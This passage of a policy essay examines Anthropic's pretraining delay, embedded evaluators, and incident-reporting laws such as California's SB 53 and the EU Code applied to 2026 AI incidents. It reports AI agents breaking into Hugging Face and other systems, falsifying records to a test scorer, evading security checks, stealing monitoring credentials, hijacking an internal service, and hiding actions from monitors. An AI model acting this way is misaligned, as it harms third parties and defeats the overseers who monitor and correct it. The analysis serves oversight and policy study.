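Many headlines conflated the first two. Johnson's article describes a six-week delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model, though it also quotes the passage where Amodei discusses the release hold separately. The difference matters because, if Anthropic finishes its new classifiers before Christmas, it can release a waiting model while the next one is still on hold. If the classifiers take until March, it may have started pre-training the next model while the finished one remains unreleased.

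Amodei mentioned a fourth restriction, a delay to the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Anthropic limited its staff's use of the model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. The delay addressed a mistake the company had admitted earlier in the year, letting staff use early versions of Mythos Preview without knowing how risky they were.

#### How much does six weeks cost?

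Amodei called the training delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would give up almost half of that lead. He said American models usually lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months.

The real cost could be lower. A company can use the extra weeks to improve its training data or methods, and it can use the computers for something else. A six-week delay at the start also doesn't have to become a six-week delay at the end, because the later stages of training and testing take time that Anthropic may be able to shorten. (That would be a poor outcome if it shortened the safety tests.)

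Moving staff is harder to make up for than a delay. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects in areas such as alignment. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley argued that readers who saw only a delay were overlooking such costs. This is probably right, because the transfer could slow Anthropic down more than a six-week delay if those employees stay in their new jobs for a year.

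The research wait, which Amodei called an experiment, is the smallest of the three. But it applies every time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Unlike a single postponement, it therefore affects how quickly one model can help produce the next.

### The delay in the prospectus

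Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay to investors on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. It had postponed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

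This was almost certainly the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. His essay gave the months and added a second purpose, better alignment. Some October coverage had called it a pause, including Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which gives the impression that Anthropic had interrupted a training run already under way.

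The prospectus described the delay as a risk that could cost Anthropic revenue and let competitors get ahead, while the essay presented it as an example for the industry to follow. The difference was not dishonest, because a sacrifice for safety is also a risk to shareholders. But it means the November announcement contained less new information than it seemed to.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz had noted a similar difference in emphasis. He read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The training delay is a modest exception, because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else to agree to it.

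### Can outsiders verify a delay?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sceptics' case that Anthropic controls both the length of the delay and the evidence for it. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts, and Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin.

The essay's dates are also vague. "At least six weeks, from November to January" could mean a move from 20 November to 1 January (exactly six weeks) or from 1 November to 31 January (13 weeks).

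Tech Trenches also points to Anthropic's commercial interests. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. The products that would soon bring in money were therefore out before the listing, while the delayed model might not have earned anything for months. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but Tech Trenches acknowledges that much of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy that day.

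None of this shows that the delay was invented. The prospectus is the best evidence that it was real, because a company can face serious legal consequences for making false statements to investors there. Tech Trenches accepts this and believes that Anthropic did move something, but fairly objects that the dates still can't be checked.

Anthropic has also accepted longer delays. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Outsiders can check part of this claim because they know when Mythos Preview went to selected partners in April and when a successor became generally available in June. They would have no similar public record for checking a claim about a delayed training run.

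#### What an embedded evaluator could check

In September, before he announced the delay, Amodei had committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to giving outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

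An evaluator with that access could check most of what Anthropic said about the training delay. Planning documents from before the decision would show whether Anthropic had intended to start in November, and computing schedules would show whether it had reserved the machines. In January, the machines' records would show when the run began. A large training run uses so much computing power that it would be very hard to hide from someone who could see these records.

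The evaluator would have more trouble establishing how long the delay was, because large projects often slip. If engineers had planned to start on 20 November but would not have been ready until 10 December anyway, waiting until 1 January would delay them by only about three weeks. The six-week figure would then be too high even if every document were genuine.

Anthropic could make future delays easier to check, without giving outsiders internal access, by publishing a cryptographic hash of each planned start date and revealing the date afterwards. It published hashes for unfixed software flaws in April. A hash wouldn't prove that the plan was realistic, but it would prevent the company from inventing an earlier date later.

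The research wait would be harder to verify than the training delay. An evaluator could see from usage records whether staff had used a new model during the 14 days. But safety research is exempt, and the same work can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a researcher might use the new model to find mistakes in training data, and removing them could make the next model safer and more capable. Anthropic decides whether such work counts as safety research, so the evaluator would have to judge the researcher's purpose as well as read the records.

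### Have the evaluators arrived?

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Johnson names METR, the biological-risk group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, which together can cover more than model behaviour. OpenAI had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have given evaluators less access than they promised. In his response to Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz called the companies' original commitments excellent but wrote that they had not entirely held up in practice. Both companies were giving evaluators some access and doing useful work with them, but neither was giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

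That concern is understandable, because an evaluator who works with several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. But a company would also want to keep its rivals from learning when a training run is planned, how much computing is reserved for it and how secure the weights are. If Anthropic withholds that kind of information from its evaluators, they can't verify the delay.

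In the pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had only limited access, but they found a way to hide agents' actions from internal monitors, which no outsider could have found using the public version of ChatGPT. The check was still incomplete when they published, because they had only OpenAI's word that it had fixed the vulnerabilities they reported.

Evaluators also need permission to publish what they find. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI could remove any non-public information. An evaluator of Anthropic's training delay could limit its report to the original start date, the actual start date and a judgement on whether Anthropic had made the security and alignment improvements it gave as reasons for waiting. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. If METR published its opinion before the run began, outsiders could compare it with Anthropic's.

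## Voluntary disclosure and mandatory reporting compared on the 2026 incidents

Outside evaluators can check only what a developer lets them see, and most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents also became public only because developers allowed it. Reporting laws are supposed to make governments less dependent on a company's goodwill. The Hugging Face intrusion was the first big test of these laws, and it is doubtful that any of them required OpenAI to report it.

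### The deadlines in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its models were probably the intruders. It published its first notice the next day, before any of the reporting periods would end if counted from 20 July. The 72 hours in New York's and Illinois's laws would end on 23 July, the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and California's 15 days on 4 August.

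A filed report must include details that a public notice can omit. California's short form includes the date of the incident, which OpenAI's notice left out. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires much more in a first report: the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer can estimate the dates and note what it doesn't yet know. A report on 25 July would have given the EU's AI Office at least rough dates, two days before Hugging Face published its reconstruction. OpenAI would then have had to file an update by 22 August, four days before its technical report.

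All this assumes that the laws applied.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Did the intrusion meet the definition? | Deadline if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not, though one clause is arguable | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Same definitions as California | 23 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Same definitions as California | 23 July |
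| EU AI Act, with the Code | Yes, but no fines until August 2026 | Plausibly, if the Act covers the models involved | 25 July |

Under the older breach laws, the duty to report would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face, and only if the agents had copied personal data.

### Did it count in California?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

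He was plainly right about three of SB 53's four definitions. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth, a model's deception of its developer, is harder to dismiss. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation, but the exception in AGORA's copy of the law probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's test, because it measured hacking and wasn't designed to bring out deception.

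The outside investigators found that agents had falsified records of their actions, which is a form of deception. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and read secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

OpenAI's best defence is that the law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' falsified records were minor and seem to have been aimed at the test's scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. Stealing private code from one company also doesn't obviously show a higher risk of 50 deaths. But unsupervised cyberattacks are among the conduct the law lists under catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents had joined an attack that nobody ordered. The state's reading is defensible,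 but a stricter official could have reached the opposite conclusion.

Snow also spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings. California's 15-day reporting period runs from the discovery of the incident, so evidence of deception that emerged during the investigation might have started the period later. If OpenAI first learned of the falsified records on 16 August, the last day of the investigators' visits, it would have had until 31 August to report. In September, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't establish whether this incident was reportable.

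State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right, because that bill covered failed controls and unrequested actions by a model even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the intrusion met the bill's vague test of increased risk.

### Do EU duties reach an internal model?

The intrusion could well be a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the EU's Code. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cyberattacks, so the breach would also have to fit one of the Act's categories, most likely serious harm to property.

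The Next Web raises a more basic doubt about whether the EU's duties apply. They begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work. If that exempts the research model, a developer has fewer duties for its most experimental model than for the product it sells.

OpenAI would have a weaker argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents. OpenAI had released a preview of Sol in June. The Code covers incidents to which a model contributed directly or indirectly, so Sol didn't have to be the main cause. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, but the Code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

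Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can also apply to models that no customer has used. It reads the law as applying once a company deploys a system internally or someone uses the system's output in the EU, as European staff might. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into use. The run that led to the intrusion was a test, so this exemption favours OpenAI unless its staff were already using the research model for other work.

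OpenAI signed the Code, which commits it to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". It could have filed a report without conceding that the Act required one. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Medicare, Gemini and the German wiki

A deadline would have made more difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, so reporting deadlines of 72 hours, five days and 15 days would have fallen on 15, 17 and 27 August at the latest. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least two weeks after the longest deadline would have passed.

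But no law in the table clearly applied. The incident caused no known injuries, and OpenAI has not reported any deception by the model. New York's law had not yet taken effect. In Europe, OpenAI could have argued that the model was experimental and that harm to an Australian agency was not the EU's concern. Even a report to California would have reached Australia only if officials chose to pass it on.

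Without knowing when Google found out about Gemini's three break-ins in May, it's impossible to say whether the company would have missed a deadline. California's definitions would probably exclude these break-ins too, because they caused no injury. In Europe, however, Google could not use the argument about internal models if the Gemini version involved was already on sale.

OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the German wiki its agents had used to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The filing is surprising because the agents had stolen nothing and nobody had shown measurable harm, so the Code set no obvious deadline. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay"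 or only after researchers had exposed the episode.

### The case for leaving disclosure to developers

A reporting deadline matters most when only the developer knows about an incident. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that voluntary disclosure can be fast. OpenAI told the public a day after identifying its models, while the strictest of these laws would have allowed three days. But the victim had already announced the break-in and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. In the Services Australia case, the agency did not know about the incident, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to write to it.

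Voluntary reports can also be much more detailed than mandatory ones. OpenAI published a long technical report and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning, whereas California's form requires only a short description. The difference is partly due to California's form, since the EU Code's final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs to the model and any safeguard failures. OpenAI left the full prompt out of its public report, and the outside investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A report under the EU Code would have given the AI Office information on both, though the public might not have seen it.

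A broad duty could produce so many trivial reports that a small state office might miss the serious cases. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October. But a hundred reports a year is only about two a week, and an agency can sort them by severity. The Code also lets a developer add similar incidents that occur within the reporting period to its first report. Under the Code, near misses count as background to an incident and do not each need a report.

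Mandatory publication could also expose unrepaired flaws. OpenAI withheld the name of JFrog's software until a fix was ready, and a rule that forced it to publish earlier would have helped attackers. That is a good reason not to require immediate publication, but a law can still require a confidential report, as the state laws do. A government database of unrepaired flaws would itself attract hackers, so a first report should leave out the technical details needed to exploit them.

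### The case for compulsory reports

When developers had no duty to report incidents, the public often learned of them because someone else had revealed them or was about to. This happened with both Gemini and the German wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks. Press inquiries can't prompt developers to disclose incidents that journalists have no reason to suspect.

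Developers also decide what outsiders may investigate. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion but told Mission Local that it contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought the question of what the company had known, and when, was still open. The investigators had accepted terms that prevented them from answering it.

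A company's first explanation may also be too favourable. According to Mowshowitz's summary of criticism by Calvin, Anthropic wrote in a letter to Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. California's SB 53 offers some protection by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which probably covers most early mistakes.

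The main weakness of mandatory reporting is that developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. A deadline that starts at discovery may give developers a reason not to look for incidents. A reporting law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their models.

Mandatory reports also don't replace an investigation. A form can record that staff let an evaluation continue after an alert, but an investigator has to question the people who made that decision. As the Hugging Face case showed, a strict deadline doesn't help if the definition of a reportable incident excludes what happened.

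Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require firms to publish their agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked and what the agents did. This would let outsiders check a company's interpretation of an incident. Publishing quickly would be risky, since traces from the July intrusion may contain attack methods and other people's passwords. Giving full traces to a regulator and publishing an edited version later would keep most of the benefit.

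### Federal or state rules

From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to several states under different deadlines. A single federal rule would be simpler. The federal government is also better able than a state to warn a foreign victim or look for patterns in incidents across the country. In September, the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which no state could easily have done.

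US representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still prefers federal rules and told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning. Sam Altman also called for federal regulation in September. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would require developers to disclose how they assess and reduce the risks of frontier models. In return, Congress would stop states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years.

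The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. In February 2026, Wiener called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought SB 53, his own law, would make a good national standard. That now seems too generous, because a national version with the same definitions would probably not have covered any of the summer's incidents.

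Congress could avoid the choice by setting a minimum and letting states go further. Dario Amodei proposed this in November, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules in many areas. An earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

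The state laws also leave room for a federal system. If a developer chooses to meet New York's duty through an approved federal rule, it must send the state copies of its federal incident reports when it files them, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. The developer could then write one report for both governments.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no other major AI company had called for changes to the law.

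Its most useful part is the definition of those incidents, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition may include failed attempts. It gives very different results from the current law when applied to the 2026 incidents.

| Incident | SB 53's current definitions | OpenAI's proposed definition |
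|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Probably excluded | Included |
| Anthropic's model takes credentials from a real company | Probably excluded | Included |
| OpenAI's model enters the Medicare service | Probably excluded | Probably included |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | Probably excluded | Probably included |
| OpenAI's agents fill the German wiki | Probably excluded | Probably excluded, since anyone could edit it |
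| Agents compromise OpenAI's own systems | Probably excluded | Excluded unless outsiders' data is at risk |

The last row shows a serious gap. The agents gained control of an internal OpenAI service about a week before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. A report at that point might have prompted someone outside OpenAI to ask why the evaluations were about to resume. California could close this gap by adding a model's unauthorised control of its developer's own systems to the list.

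Monitoring alone would also leave the developer free to keep its findings private. The legislature would need to make these incidents reportable and set a deadline. It could copy New York's, which is 72 hours after the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident by mid-August if it had understood the incident by then.

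Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to adapt to new threats. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That review doesn't include the definition of "critical safety incident", the one that caused problems in 2026.

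### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlined possible legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, notes that it came shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. He proposed these principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also publish major incidents that their models cause.
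2. **Testing and audits.** A government body or an approved outside organisation would test models and audit developers. Authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Developers would have to admit them by law, as Anthropic had already promised to do.
4. **A waiting period.** A longer version of Anthropic's 14-day research wait would become compulsory for much more capable models, and regulators could extend it.
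5. **Standards that rise with capability.** Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that didn't meet the safety and security standards for its level.

The duty to publish major incidents goes further than the state laws, under which companies report in confidence. It would give customers and researchers information that only officials might otherwise see. Its value would depend on the definition of "major". Under a federal law with California's definitions, Anthropic could have kept all four of its break-ins private. The duty would also need an exception for unrepaired flaws, and victims would need a separate, faster warning.

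The power to block internal use is a bigger change. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The Decoder reports that Amodei compared this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft before they enter service. The comparison fits the summer's incidents poorly, because the most damaging model broke into Hugging Face during a test and OpenAI never meant to release it. The November version would let authorities stop such a model, but only if they knew there was a problem. They would have had no reason to intervene if OpenAI had not told them about the June alert.

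Anthropic also wants limits on the government's power to block models, to avoid heavy-handed regulation. This concern is reasonable, given that the government cut off Fable 5 with a private letter, and Amodei's plan would require the authorities to follow clear procedures. But Calvin complained that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have made it enormously hard for the executive branch to block a model. The power would be of little use if the standard of proof were impossible to meet.

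Amodei would also keep ordinary civil liability, so a developer that followed every AI rule could still have to pay for damage caused by its carelessness. This would help a company like the payroll firm in the earlier example, since a fine paid to the state would not cover the cost of rebuilding its server.

### Trusting and verifying

On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to carry out laws like SB 53. The report explains how the law is meant to divide the work between companies and government. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about their models. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

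This is a sensible design, but California can't verify incidents it never hears about. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and develop stronger outside assessment. They also identify decisions officials must make early, such as how to sort reports by urgency. They expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Such a report would have helped Services Australia if OpenAI had been required to send it one.

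The report also illustrates how few people have the necessary expertise. One of its writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and another works for Anthropic. A member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason to publish the criteria that officials use to judge companies, though they don't discredit the report's recommendations.

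Some lawmakers didn't want to wait for new legislation. In early September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked leading developers to negotiate a joint pact on the pace of AI development, with outsiders verifying compliance. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the lawmakers didn't intend the pact to replace government action. A pact could start sooner than a law and cover several states or countries, but a company could leave it.

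### The complaint about missing risk ratings

The clearest accusation that OpenAI has broken SB 53 concerns its model releases rather than its incident reporting. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project accused the company of violating the law at least three times, with its June preview of GPT-5.6, its July release of the full model and its launch of GPT-6 Astra.

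OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to rating each new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The system cards for the three releases did not include these ratings. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the three alleged violations could cost OpenAI up to $3 million.

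OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and published the results. This is a fair answer on cyberattacks, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described the evidence. An outsider could learn more from that rating and evidence than from a score of three.

This answer is much weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of such risks. OpenAI may have made the assessment and left the rating out of the system card, in which case it should be able to produce the document. If it didn't make the assessment, it's hard to see how it followed its own framework.

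The complaint is also relevant to the Hugging Face case because SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use. California could therefore examine whether OpenAI followed its framework when staff let the evaluation continue in June, even if the intrusion was not reportable.

### Investigations so far

By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. Only he can sue under SB 53, so his decision will determine whether the Midas Project's accusation has any legal consequences. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

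Other states acted without an AI law. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. These demands can cover internal messages that neither an incident form nor the outside review covered. They are probably the best chance of learning who at OpenAI understood the warnings before the intrusion.

Congress has had less success. Members demanded important records from OpenAI but had received little by early September, according to Mission Local. Axios reported that month that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. At the end of September, Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed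 the Hugging Face intrusion, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

Regnier said in September that the European Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI about the wiki incident. He also warned that incident reports had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The Commission had not announced any enforcement action at that point. It can also fine developers for providing incomplete information, so a vague report carries some risk.

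In 2025, California legislators introduced AB 1405, which proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which proposed independent organisations that could certify AI models. Neither bill, as introduced, would have changed which incidents a developer has to report, though better auditors might still find incidents that a company had missed or misclassified.

The most prominent federal response was voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. An auditor who reads old test records might well find a forgotten break-in. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company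 could ignore the auditor without breaking the law.
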